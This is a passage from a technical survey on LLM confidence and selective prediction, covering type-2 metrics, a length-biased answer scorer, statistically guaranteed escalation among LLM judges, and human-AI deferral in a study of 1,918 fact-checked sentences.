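| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 12.3% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 96.3% | 6.7% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 4.4% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 51.2% | 51.4% | 29.8% | 1.02 |

The last row shows a small open model that the researchers had trained to recognize which questions it could answer. It had the highest type-2 d′ of any model they tested, but it was wrong on about three in ten of the questions it classified as answerable. Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest type-2 d′ in the table and classified about 88% of the questions it got wrong as answerable, yet its selective risk was less than a quarter of the small model's because it made so few mistakes.

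The M-ratio has the same limitation. In Servajean and Servajean's results on speech and writing, DeepSeek had the higher d′ (2.52 against 2.30), while Mistral-Medium had the higher M-ratio (0.77 against 0.65) and AUROC2 (0.67 against 0.63). If the two kinds of sentence were equally common and neither model strongly favored one answer, DeepSeek would have an accuracy of about 90% and an AUGRC of about 0.040, against about 87% and 0.045 for Mistral-Medium. DeepSeek would therefore let through slightly fewer errors on average. This is a counterexample to a claim in a survey. *Metacognition in LLMs* suggests that a model with a higher d′ but a lower M-ratio would do worse at selective prediction than a less accurate model with a higher M-ratio.

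### A scorer that depended on answer length

In the second version of Cacioli's paper, Mistral had the lowest accuracy of the four models, at 42.7%, but the most informative confidence, with an AUROC2 of 0.855. Gemma-2 had the highest accuracy and the least informative confidence. The third version, two weeks later, corrected a scoring method that had been biased by answer length, and Mistral's confidence was no longer the most informative.

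The original scorer compared each answer with a list of accepted ones. It required an exact match or a similarity of at least 0.85, where similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of the two texts. If the accepted answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra", 8 characters match and the texts total 44 characters. The similarity is 16/44, or 0.36, so a scorer using this rule marks the answer wrong.

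Models that tend to answer in sentences therefore lose more correct answers than models that give only a name. This lowers their measured accuracy, and it can also make their confidence look better than it is. Suppose a model writes 50 short answers with high confidence and 50 long ones with lower confidence, and gets 30 of each right. Its confidence depends only on length and says nothing about correctness. Now suppose the scorer rejects 20 of the 30 correct long answers:

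| | Truly right | Truly wrong | Scored right | Scored wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, high confidence | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Long, lower confidence | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

Measured accuracy falls from 60% to 40%, while AUROC2 rises from 0.5 to 0.71. The model now appears to have low accuracy but confidence that predicts its mistakes well, when its low confidence is actually predicting the scorer's mistakes. If the long answers had the higher confidence, the same scoring error would lower AUROC2 to 0.29. More data wouldn't help in either case, because the error in the gold labels would repeat in every new batch.

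*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes this kind of distortion, drawing on a 2025 demonstration that used answer length as the confidence score. Length did about as well as serious methods when automatic graders compared the wording of answers, but it came last when the grader was unaffected by length.

The correction did not change the order of the two models compared above. Llama-3-Base's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 47.8% and Gemma-2's from 60.0% to 62.7%, net changes of about 250 and 135 answers out of 5,000. Their AUROC2 values each rose by only about 0.01. A scoring error can matter much more when it affects one model differently from the others, as it did with Mistral.

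Questions whose answer is a number or an option letter mostly avoid the problem, because the grader can ignore the rest of the text. But *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* points out that length still biases the score if the grader marks a response wrong whenever it can't find an option in it, and this happens more often with long responses.

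## AI judges that keep confident verdicts and pass on the rest

A scorer that compares characters misses many correct answers, so researchers often have one language model judge another's output. The judge also makes mistakes. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) proposed that a judge keep only its confident verdicts, and showed how to choose the confidence threshold to guarantee a limit on the error rate of the kept verdicts.

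Their judge sees a question and two responses and picks the better response. The gold label is the response that most human annotators preferred, so selective risk is the share of kept verdicts that disagree with people. The user sets a maximum risk, such as 10%, and the method works as follows:

1. Run the judge on a few hundred calibration items that people have labelled, and record its verdicts and confidence.
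2. For a given threshold, count the kept verdicts and the disagreements among them.
3. Use the two counts to calculate an upper limit on the disagreement rate for new items.
4. Find the lowest threshold that keeps this limit within the maximum risk, and apply it to new items. Send any item below the threshold to a stronger judge.

### How many agreements are enough

Suppose the judge keeps n calibration verdicts and people agree with all of them. If the true disagreement rate were R, this would happen with probability (1 − R)ⁿ. With R = 10% and n = 29, that is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. People would therefore agree with all 29 verdicts less than 5% of the time if the true rate were 10% or more, so 29 agreements with no disagreements are enough to certify a rate under 10% at 95% confidence. Certifying a rate under 5% takes 59 agreements with no disagreements, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8%.

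When there are some disagreements, the upper limit is the highest rate at which so few of them would still have a 5% chance of occurring. Each disagreement raises the number of kept verdicts that the user needs:

| Disagreements | Kept verdicts to certify under 10% | Kept verdicts to certify under 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 |

Two disagreements in 61 verdicts is an observed rate of 3.3%, but it is barely enough to certify a risk under 10%. The gap narrows with more data. A set of 500 kept verdicts can include about 38 disagreements, or 7.6%, and still meet the same limit. With very little data, the bound is almost useless. The checker in the earlier example kept six verdicts, one of them wrong, which certifies only that its risk is under about 58%.

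### Searching for a threshold

The 95% confidence applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. An analyst who tries many thresholds and picks the most permissive one that passes is more likely to accept one that passed by luck. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 64%. Tests of different thresholds on the same items overlap, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

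The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each test has to hold at 99.95% confidence, and showing that the disagreement rate is under 10% takes 73 agreements in a row instead of 29.

Jung and colleagues avoid this with fixed-sequence testing. They start at the strictest threshold, lower it in steps fixed in advance, and stop at the first failure. The search can select a threshold where the true risk is too high only if the first such threshold tested passes. That test has at most a 5% chance of a false pass, so the same limit applies to the whole search.

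The drawback is that one stretch of high risk ends the search, even if the risk would fall again at a lower threshold, as in the earlier example with ten verdicts. The strictest threshold also has to keep enough verdicts to pass on its own.

### Three judges in order of cost

The coverage a judge can achieve under this guarantee depends on how well its confidence ranks correct verdicts above incorrect ones. The probability that a model gave to its own verdict did this poorly. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot responses, its AUROC2 was 0.64 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.46, worse than chance, for the much smaller Mistral-7B. Jung and colleagues instead showed the judge five examples of one annotator's choices and asked it to predict that annotator's verdict. They repeated this for five annotators and averaged the probabilities. AUROC2 rose to 0.72 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.63 for Mistral-7B.

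They then ordered three judges from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Each has its own confidence threshold, calibrated on the items for which the earlier judges withheld a verdict. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence also falls below its threshold, the item gets no verdict. The overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The researchers allowed a 10% chance that the guarantee would fail and divided it equally among the three judges.

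The table shows results for pairs of summaries from the TL;DR dataset, with a target of 90% agreement. Each of the 1,000 random splits of the data used 500 items for calibration.

| Method | Coverage | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo on every item | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, lowest threshold with under 10% disagreement in calibration | 57.7% | 47.5% |
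| Three judges with the bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

A threshold that just meets the target on the calibration items misses it about half the time on new ones (third row). The bound leaves a margin for this. In the last row, the success rate almost doubles while coverage falls by two points, although the judges and their confidence scores also differ. On Chatbot Arena conversations, with a target of 85%, the three judges covered 63.2% of items and met the target in 91.0% of splits. GPT-4-turbo gave only 17.5% of the verdicts.

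### When confidence ranks verdicts poorly

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that agreement with people doesn't always rise with these confidence scores. They trained a small neural network to produce a better score from the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example annotations. They trained it on pairs of items, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, to score the first higher by some margin. A wide margin separates the two groups more clearly but is harder to achieve on noisy data, so the training procedure adjusts the margin.

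This raised AUROC2 for every judge and dataset tested. For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, AUROC2 rose from 0.58 with simulated annotators to 0.67. The method requires about 3,000 extra training examples for each dataset, several times the 500 used for calibration.

The effect on the guarantee was smaller. The researchers tested two chains of three judges on four datasets, allowing a 10% chance of failure, so about 90% of splits should have met the target. With the new score, the share that met it ranged from 42.8% to 94.8%, and was above 90% in only two of the eight combinations of chain and dataset. These were still the best results of any score they tried.

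Jin and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to confidence that doesn't rise steadily with agreement, but fixed-sequence testing doesn't require that it does. A poor ranking should make the search stop early, which lowers coverage without breaking the guarantee. Part of the shortfall may be chance, because agreement on a limited set of test items can miss the target even when the true rate meets it. But chance can't explain the result for one older confidence score, which kept 58.6% of the items on one dataset and met the target in none of 1,000 splits. A valid bound on randomly split data shouldn't fail every time, so something else was probably wrong with the procedure or the data.

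Ranking verdicts by confidence also works less well when the judge has more responses to choose from. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement at 20 confidence thresholds and counted how often a stricter threshold had lower agreement than a looser one. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, this happened in 14% of comparisons with five candidate summaries, 24% with ten and 34% with twenty. A random order would give about 50%.

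Their explanation is that the judge has to spread its probability over more candidates. This must also lower confidence more for some items than for others, because lowering every item's confidence by the same proportion would leave the ranking unchanged. For example, a judge might split its probability among several near-identical good summaries and look unsure, even though it has ruled out all the bad ones.

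Their solution has two stages. The first makes a shortlist long enough to include the response people prefer in, say, 90% of cases. The second picks one response from the shortlist if it leads the others by a large enough margin, and otherwise abstains. Within each stage, stricter thresholds had lower agreement than looser ones in at most 8% of comparisons. The two guarantees multiply, so 90% for each stage gives 81% overall. The overall guarantee also assumes that the shortlist misses the preferred response no more often on items where the second stage picks a response than on all items, which the researchers support with data but do not prove.

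### Searching the web before abstaining

A judge may be unsure only because it lacks a fact it could look up. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) have a judge mark another model's answer to a factual question as true or false without seeing the correct answer. If the judge is unsure, the system searches the web for the question and asks the judge again with the top three results. If the judge is still unsure, it abstains.

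With a maximum risk of 20%, this raised the coverage of the judge Qwen3-8B from 7% to 82% on Natural Questions and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Much of the gain came from more accurate verdicts rather than better confidence estimates. Across all the Natural Questions items, the judge was right 54% of the time from memory and 79% with search results. At 79%, a judge needs to withhold very few verdicts to reach the 80% accuracy that the risk limit requires.

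The change of prompt, rather than the search results, may explain much of the increase in coverage on HotpotQA from 5% to 74%. As a control, the researchers gave the judge the second prompt with the space for search results left empty, and coverage was still 57%.

The guarantee also has a gap because the main results don't correct for the search over thresholds. The method has two thresholds, and these results use whichever pair gives the highest coverage, out of as many as a million pairs. With a Bonferroni correction, coverage falls from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA. That correction is too strict because neighboring pairs of thresholds keep almost the same items. Badshah and colleagues argue that the uncorrected version works in practice because the error rate averaged over 100 random splits never exceeded the target. But the guarantee is supposed to hold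 for at least 95% of calibration sets, and the average can be below the target even if many individual splits exceed it.

### A cheap judge in front of GPT-6

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested escalation with newer models. TypeSafe AI's JEV returns a probability for each allowed verdict and writes no text. It costs about 4 cents per 1,000 judgments, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs about $12. Both were right on 92.5% of pairs from RewardBench, a collection of mostly ordinary comparisons. On JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out whether a solution is correct, JEV scored 78.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1%.

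JEV's confidence was also less useful on some material. RM-Bench presents the same right and wrong answers in several writing styles. JEV's AUROC2 was 0.84 when the two answers had the same style, but fell to 0.76 when the wrong answer was written more elaborately. Accuracy also fell, from 85.4% to 76.6%, so some of the drop in AUROC2 may reflect the harder type-1 task. On long answers that JEV had to check without reference text, AUROC2 was 0.50, and no confidence threshold would have helped.

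For the main test, the researchers used 96 pairs to set a confidence threshold of 0.9, then applied it to 1,610 new pairs. JEV kept 68.5% of its verdicts and passed the other pairs to GPT-6. The combination was right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. The combination could beat GPT-6 because JEV was sometimes confident and right where GPT-6 was wrong.

The withheld pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors, so its type-2 false-alarm rate was 0.15. Its accuracy on all the pairs was 90.9%, so the selective risk of the 68.5% of verdicts it kept was 0.15 × 0.091 / 0.685, or about 2%.

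The researchers' rule for choosing a threshold limits the loss of accuracy compared with GPT-6, rather than disagreement with people. They allowed a loss of two points. In simulations, thresholds chosen by the average loss on the labelled pairs exceeded this limit 40–50% of the time, however many labels they used. Using a cautious estimate of the loss instead reduced the rate to about 5% with roughly 100 labels. Jung and colleagues found a similar difference on TL;DR.

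A live test of the cautious rule used 570 pairs from two new sources, on which JEV was right 76.1% of the time and GPT-6 90.2%. The rule set stricter thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, and JEV passed 74% of the pairs to GPT-6. The combination was exactly as accurate as GPT-6 alone and cost about a quarter less.

### Limits of the guarantee

The binomial bound applies to new items only if they resemble the calibration items, though some changes do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from one group of chatbots and tested on responses from another, and the judges still met their targets in more than 90% of splits. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later and got many different pages, but average error rates stayed below the targets.

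Other changes matter more. Among the RM-Bench verdicts that JEV gave with at least 90% confidence, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was the more elaborate one, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate. A user who calibrated on the first kind of pair would get about five times the expected error rate on the second. Even if the calibration set included both kinds, the guarantee would cover only the average error rate across them.

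The guarantee also covers only agreement with the gold labels, which may be wrong. If annotators tend to prefer elaborate answers even when they are wrong, a judge that shares this preference can meet the guarantee while repeating their mistakes. In the JEV study, a reviewer who couldn't see the labels or verdicts rechecked 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged on HaluEval, a test of whether answers fit the supplied evidence. For 24 of them, the evidence did not support the gold label. In the main results of Badshah and colleagues, the gold labels come from another language model that compares each answer with a reference. When the labels were based on exact wording instead, one judge's coverage on Natural Questions fell from 56% to zero at a maximum risk of 15%.

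A bound on the kept verdicts doesn't cover how well a stronger model or a person will judge the rest. On TL;DR, 44% of the pairs ended up with no verdict. Such items can be hard for people too. On a sample from Chatbot Arena, an average of 82% of annotators chose the majority's preferred response when the AI judges had withheld a verdict, compared with 90% when the judges had given one.

GPT-6 also did worse on the pairs that JEV passed to it. Going by the figures for the 1,610 pairs, it got about one in six of the passed pairs wrong, compared with 7.5% of all the pairs. These mistakes made up roughly four-fifths of the combination's errors, so even if every verdict JEV kept had been correct, overall accuracy would have risen only from 93.4% to about 95%.

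## Human and AI fact-checkers rating the same 1,918 sentences

JEV passed the pairs it was unsure about to a model at least as accurate as itself. Passing an AI's doubtful items to people may also give better results than the AI alone, even if the people are less accurate than the AI overall. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) by having people and an AI check the same 1,918 sentences for factual accuracy.

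### The sentences and the ratings

The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a representative example, the user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is Gemini's statement that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae. Three people trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the gold label. The researchers dropped any sentence that one of the three thought didn't need checking.

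The AI was a fine-tuned version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now several generations old. It splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs that broke the required format, which left an average of 33 per sentence. The AI's rating is the majority verdict of those runs, and its confidence is the share of runs that gave that verdict. If 20 of 33 runs give the verdict "accurate", the rating is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. Only two verdicts occurred, so confidence can't fall below 0.5.

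The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a site for online study participants. The researchers screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters could research each sentence online, and each sentence received an average of 5.5 ratings. The most common rating became the human verdict, with ties counting as "inaccurate". Raters could also choose "can't confidently assess", which the researchers scored as a wrong answer.

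The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people averaged 75.1%, and the human majority was right on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same majority, which is also below the AI.)

### Sending 280 sentences to people

Jain and colleagues kept the AI's rating when its confidence was above a threshold and used the human majority's rating otherwise. At a threshold of 0.62, people decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences. The middle row of the table is calculated from the published figures in the other two rows.

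| | AI | People | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confidence 0.62 or lower (280) | 60.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| AI confidence above 0.62 (1,638) | about 92% | about 82% | about 92% |
| All sentences (1,918) | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% |

Human accuracy was about 11 points lower on the sentences the AI was unsure about than on the rest, while the AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower.

To see how much this adds, let a be the AI's accuracy on the items it withholds and h the people's accuracy on those same items. With coverage c and selective risk r, the AI alone has an accuracy of c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a. The combination has an accuracy of c(1 − r) + (1 − c)h. The kept items count equally in both, so

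gain = (1 − c)(h − a)

The gain in overall accuracy is the share of sentences sent to people, multiplied by the difference between people's accuracy and the AI's on those sentences. Here it is 0.146 × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points, which raises overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3% and means about 30 more sentences are rated correctly.

Overall human accuracy, 80.6%, doesn't appear in the formula, and substituting it for h would have predicted a gain of 2.9 points, nearly twice the real one. The AI's curves give c and a, which equals p(1 − H)/(1 − c), but not h, so two AI systems with identical curves could gain very different amounts from the same group of people. Finding h requires human ratings of the items the AI is unsure about.

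*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by Jain, gives an equivalent formula that counts individual items. The gain is the share of items on which routing replaces a wrong AI answer with a right human one, minus the share on which it replaces a right AI answer with a wrong human one. Items that both get right or both get wrong add nothing, so the overlap between human and AI errors limits the gain from any division of judgments.

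The formula also shows that raising the threshold helps only while people do better than the AI on the extra sentences they are given. The combination was at or near its best at 0.62 and stayed ahead of the AI alone over a range of thresholds below 0.74. If the lead was gone by 0.74, people must have made about 30 more mistakes than the AI on the sentences between 0.62 and 0.74. A user could therefore set the threshold at 0.70, see that the combination still beats the AI alone, and not notice that people were doing worse than the AI on the extra sentences.

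### The AI's position on both curves

The published percentages are enough to reconstruct an approximate table of the AI's right and wrong ratings:

| AI confidence | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,513 | 125 | 1,638 |
| 0.62 or lower | 169 | 111 | 280 |
| Total | 1,682 | 236 | 1,918 |

These counts give one point on each curve. All four values are derived, and the paper doesn't report them:

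- Coverage is about 85%.
- Selective risk is about 7.7%, before rounding the counts.
- The type-2 hit rate, H, is about 0.90.
- The type-2 false-alarm rate, F, is about 0.53.

Ranking the sentences by the AI's confidence placed 111 of its 236 errors among the 280 withheld sentences, so about half of the errors remain among the sentences left to the AI. A perfect ranking would have placed all 236 among the withheld sentences, and a random choice of 280 sentences would have included about 34.

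Even if people had judged all 280 sentences correctly, the combination would have reached only 93.5%, because the other 125 errors are in sentences that nobody looks at.

Some of these errors probably occur because the AI's confidence is a vote share, which measures how consistently it reaches a verdict. If it finds the same misleading web page in every run, it can be wrong 33 times out of 33 and have a confidence of 1. Others may be errors in the gold labels. The researchers reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate, but if the AI was right and the gold label wrong on 2% of the 1,638 kept sentences, that would account for about 33 of the 125 apparent errors.

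One point is not enough to calculate AUROC2. Connecting it to the two ends of the type-2 ROC curve with straight lines gives an area of about 0.68, and finer thresholds would probably raise that figure. Drawing the whole curve requires each sentence's vote share and gold label.

### The missing human curve

Raters also reported their confidence in each rating on a four-point scale, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". Jain and colleagues did not use these reports in their analysis, so there is no human curve to compare with the AI's.

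The published figures show only where the human risk–coverage curve ends, at 100% coverage and 19.4% selective risk. The 71.3% accuracy on the 280 sentences isn't another point on that curve, because those sentences were selected by the AI's confidence rather than the people's own.

This leaves open whether people know when they shouldn't overrule the AI. They got about 80 of the 280 sentences wrong, and the AI was probably right on some of those. Suppose people were unsure about 60 of the 280 and got 30 of them right, while the AI got 40 right. Returning those 60 to the AI would add 10 correct ratings, or about half a percentage point of overall accuracy. The confidence reports could show whether such a group exists. So could the human vote share, since a 3–2 majority is presumably less reliable than a unanimous one.

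### Using whoever is more likely to be right

Chow's character-reading machine incurred the same loss for every character it rejected. But people who take over from an AI do better on some items than on others, and learning to defer is the study of how an AI should allow for this. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the term in *Predict Responsibly* and proved that the ordinary reject option is a special case of learning to defer, in which the person taking over has the same expected loss on every item.

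Their example is an AI that looks for melanoma and has low confidence on a rare type without pigment, which it is poor at recognizing. An ordinary reject rule would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the AI should decide. For an illness that the doctor knows well, the AI should hand cases to the doctor even when it is fairly confident.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule that minimizes errors. Let a(x) be the probability that the AI is right on item x, and h(x) the probability that the person is. The person should decide whenever

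h(x) ≥ a(x)

This rule also followed from Koriat and Goldsmith's payoffs when a second evaluator judged the withheld items, but here the second evaluator's accuracy can vary from item to item.

Asking a person usually costs more than using the AI's rating. If consulting people on an item costs k, measured as a fraction of the value of one more correct judgment, they should decide only when

h(x) − a(x) > k

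*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a model that can pass items to one that needs more compute, and the same reasoning applies to people.

In the first round of the fact-checking study, people gave about 25 ratings an hour, so the 5.5 ratings behind each majority took about 13 minutes. Suppose judging one more sentence correctly is worth an hour of a rater's time. Then k is 13/60, or 0.22, and people should get a sentence only if their majority is at least 22 points more likely to be right than the AI. On the 280 sentences, their majority was right 10.8 points more often than the AI, so each additional correct judgment took about two hours of rating. Sending all 280 to people would therefore raise accuracy but not be worth the time.

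Sometimes people have time to judge only a limited number of items. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove that the best policy is then to rank items by how much better people are expected to do than the AI, and to send people the items at the top until they run out of time or their expected advantage reaches zero.

None of these rules can be applied exactly, because h(x) and a(x) are unknown for a new item. Both must be estimated from past ratings, and estimating h(x) requires a sample of human decisions on similar items.

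The best choice of AI can also depend on who judges the items it leaves out. Mozannar and Sontag describe a simple classifier and two groups of items, with a human expert who is perfect on the larger group. The classifier may do badly on both groups if it trains on everything, but the combination does much better if the classifier trains only on the smaller group and leaves the larger one to the expert. Okati and colleagues likewise show that the model that works best alone is often not the best one for working with people. Jain and colleagues trained their AI to check sentences in general, so an AI trained to do well on the sentences people misjudge might have gained more from the same raters.

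### When the AI's confidence is enough

The rule used for the 1,918 sentences depends only on the AI's confidence, not on h(x), so it can send people items on which they do worse than the AI. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that such a rule is still as good as the best one if ranking the items by a(x) gives the same order as ranking them by a(x) − h(x). This means that the items the AI is least likely to get right must also be the ones on which people have the largest advantage.

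This is always true if people are equally accurate on every item. It can also be true if people are less accurate on the items the AI finds difficult, as long as their accuracy falls more slowly than the AI's. The fact-checking data fit this pattern, at least when split into two groups. The AI was about 10 points more accurate than people on the sentences where it was confident, and 10.8 points less accurate on those where it was doubtful.

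The rule fails when people have strengths and weaknesses of their own. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of everyday claims and 60% of technical ones, while people are right on 90% and 50%. If the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, a threshold of 0.7 sends the technical claims to people, who do worse on them than the AI, and leaves the AI with the everyday claims, on which people would do better. With equal numbers of each kind, this division gets 65% of judgments right, while the AI alone would get 70%. Giving people the everyday claims and the AI the technical ones would get 75% right.

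Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that unassisted people did worse than the AI even on items where the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 37.7% of these items and people on 28.4%, so sending these items to people would have lowered accuracy on them by more than nine points.

Errors in the gold labels can also make the rule work poorly. If the label of an ambiguous sentence is close to arbitrary, neither the AI nor people can match it reliably. The AI's confidence may be low, but passing the sentence on takes raters' time without making a correct rating more likely. Jitkrittum and colleagues list label errors among the conditions in which a confidence threshold does poorly. Another is a change in the kind of items that makes the AI's confidence misleading.

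Jain and colleagues write that this method needs a well-calibrated AI. Choosing the threshold without labelled data does require calibration, because it involves comparing the AI's stated confidence with the accuracy expected of people. But if the threshold is chosen by testing different values on labelled sentences, only the ranking of sentences by the AI's confidence matters.

Even good calibration wouldn't have made the choice of threshold obvious here. Someone who assumed that people would be right 80.6% of the time on every sentence would have set it at about 0.81, well above 0.62 and beyond the range in which the combination beat the AI.

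### A threshold chosen on the test sentences

Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.62 because it was among those that gave the highest combined accuracy on the 1,918 sentences. They reported the combination's accuracy on those same sentences and named the lack of a separate set for choosing the threshold as a key limitation.

The 89.3% is therefore probably a little too high as a forecast for new sentences. The difference from the AI's 87.7% was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but that test doesn't account for the search over thresholds. The gain also comes from a small sample of 280 sentences, on which the AI's accuracy of 60.5% has a margin of error of about six points.

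The search is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because the combination beat the AI over a range of thresholds, not just 0.62. Later human ratings of the same sentences also gave a gain at 0.62, so the result doesn't depend on the original raters. But the later rounds used the same AI votes and gold labels, so if the AI happened to do unusually badly on the sentences just below 0.62, every round would repeat that accident. Choosing the threshold on half of the sentences and measuring the gain on the other half would have been a better test.

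### Showing people the AI's evidence

Jain and colleagues also tried to improve the human ratings by showing people some of the AI's work. This could easily have made the ratings less accurate, because the AI was less accurate than people on the sentences where the people needed help.

They ran ten experiments with separate groups of raters, one unassisted and nine with different kinds of assistance. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences in three of those experiments. The last figure in each row is calculated from the others in that row.

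| What raters saw | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

People who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. They were following the AI, which would have been right on only 60.5% of these sentences. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. This may be because the AI often found useful sources even when it drew the wrong conclusion from them.

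Two other attempts to make people more critical had little effect. In one experiment, raters saw the AI argue both for and against each sentence. They didn't follow its wrong verdicts, but they were right only 64.9% of the time. In other experiments, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Those who saw the AI's verdicts still followed the wrong ones.

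Of the nine kinds of assistance, only the search results and evidence gave a statistically significant improvement in overall accuracy (p = 0.023). Because nine kinds were tested, this is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a single test. If no assistance had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about one in five.

The ten experiments produced too few ratings per sentence for majority votes to help much, so Jain and colleagues ran a larger experiment with evidence-only assistance. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% in the original unassisted round. Combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. The gain formula gives almost the same figure, 91.2%, by adding 3.5 points (0.146 × 24) to 87.7%.

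The assistance may not account for the whole rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. Anyone from the earlier experiments could take part in the larger one, so many of its raters may have had practice, while the baseline ratings came from the first round.

### What changed with practice

A final set of experiments suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Jain and colleagues had people from the same pool rate all 1,918 sentences again, with and without assistance. Unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the raters who had seen the AI's evidence in the ten earlier experiments.

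The table shows the combination's accuracy with human majorities and the threshold at 0.62.

| Human ratings used | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| First round, unassisted | 89.3% |
| Larger experiment, evidence only | 91.3% |
| Final round, unassisted | 90.3% |
| Final round, evidence only | 90.5% |
| Final round, evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The final round had only 3.6 ratings per sentence, and smaller groups give less reliable majorities, so the fall from 91.3% to 90.5% doesn't show that evidence had become harmful. A comparison within the final round is fairer, and there evidence added 0.2 points, or about four sentences. Its effect on the doubtful sentences was no longer statistically significant.

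Showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, now reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The experienced raters had more accuracy to lose by following the AI, which was right on only 60.5% of those sentences.

These changes affect how best to divide the work. Giving the same 280 sentences to the unassisted majority produced a gain of 2.6 points in the final round, up from 1.6. By the gain formula, that majority must have been right on about 78% of them, up from 71.3%. As people improve, they may also overtake the AI on sentences where it is somewhat more confident, which would justify a higher threshold. In the final round, the best threshold for evidence-assisted majorities was 0.70, but raising it from 0.62 increased combined accuracy by only 0.2 points. There was thus less evidence for changing which sentences people receive than for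 changing what they are shown.

Most research on learning to defer treats human accuracy as fixed, but Jain and colleagues argue that it has to be measured again as raters gain experience. It also has to be measured again when the AI changes. A new model may be more accurate on the sentences the old model was unsure about, and unsure about different ones. The human ratings collected for the old model's 280 doubtful sentences would then no longer show what people can add to the AI's judgments.

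## Human and AI raters on eight sets of harder tasks

In the fact-checking study, people did better than the AI on the sentences it was unsure about. Xu and colleagues tested whether a similar division of work helps on other tasks. They had people and an AI answer the same questions from eight datasets, ranging from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI agents. The AI alone got 68.9% right, and the best combination got 69.3%.

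### The questions and the raters

The AI was GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. It answered each question 20 times and rated its confidence each time. Its verdict was its most frequent answer, and its confidence was the average of the ratings it gave with that answer.

The human raters were 420 non-experts recruited through Prolific. Three to five of them answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the majority answer became the human verdict. Raters could search the web and consult AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone. Using AI may have made some of their mistakes resemble the model's.

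The researchers used 40% of the items to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and kept the other 952 for testing. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of perfect routing, in which someone always knows whose answer to use. It equals the share of items that the AI, the human majority or both got right.

| Dataset | Task | Items | AI | People | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
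| FACTS Search | Factual questions that require searching | 180 | 86.7% | 69.4% | 92.8% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 180 | 80.6% | 61.1% | 89.4% |
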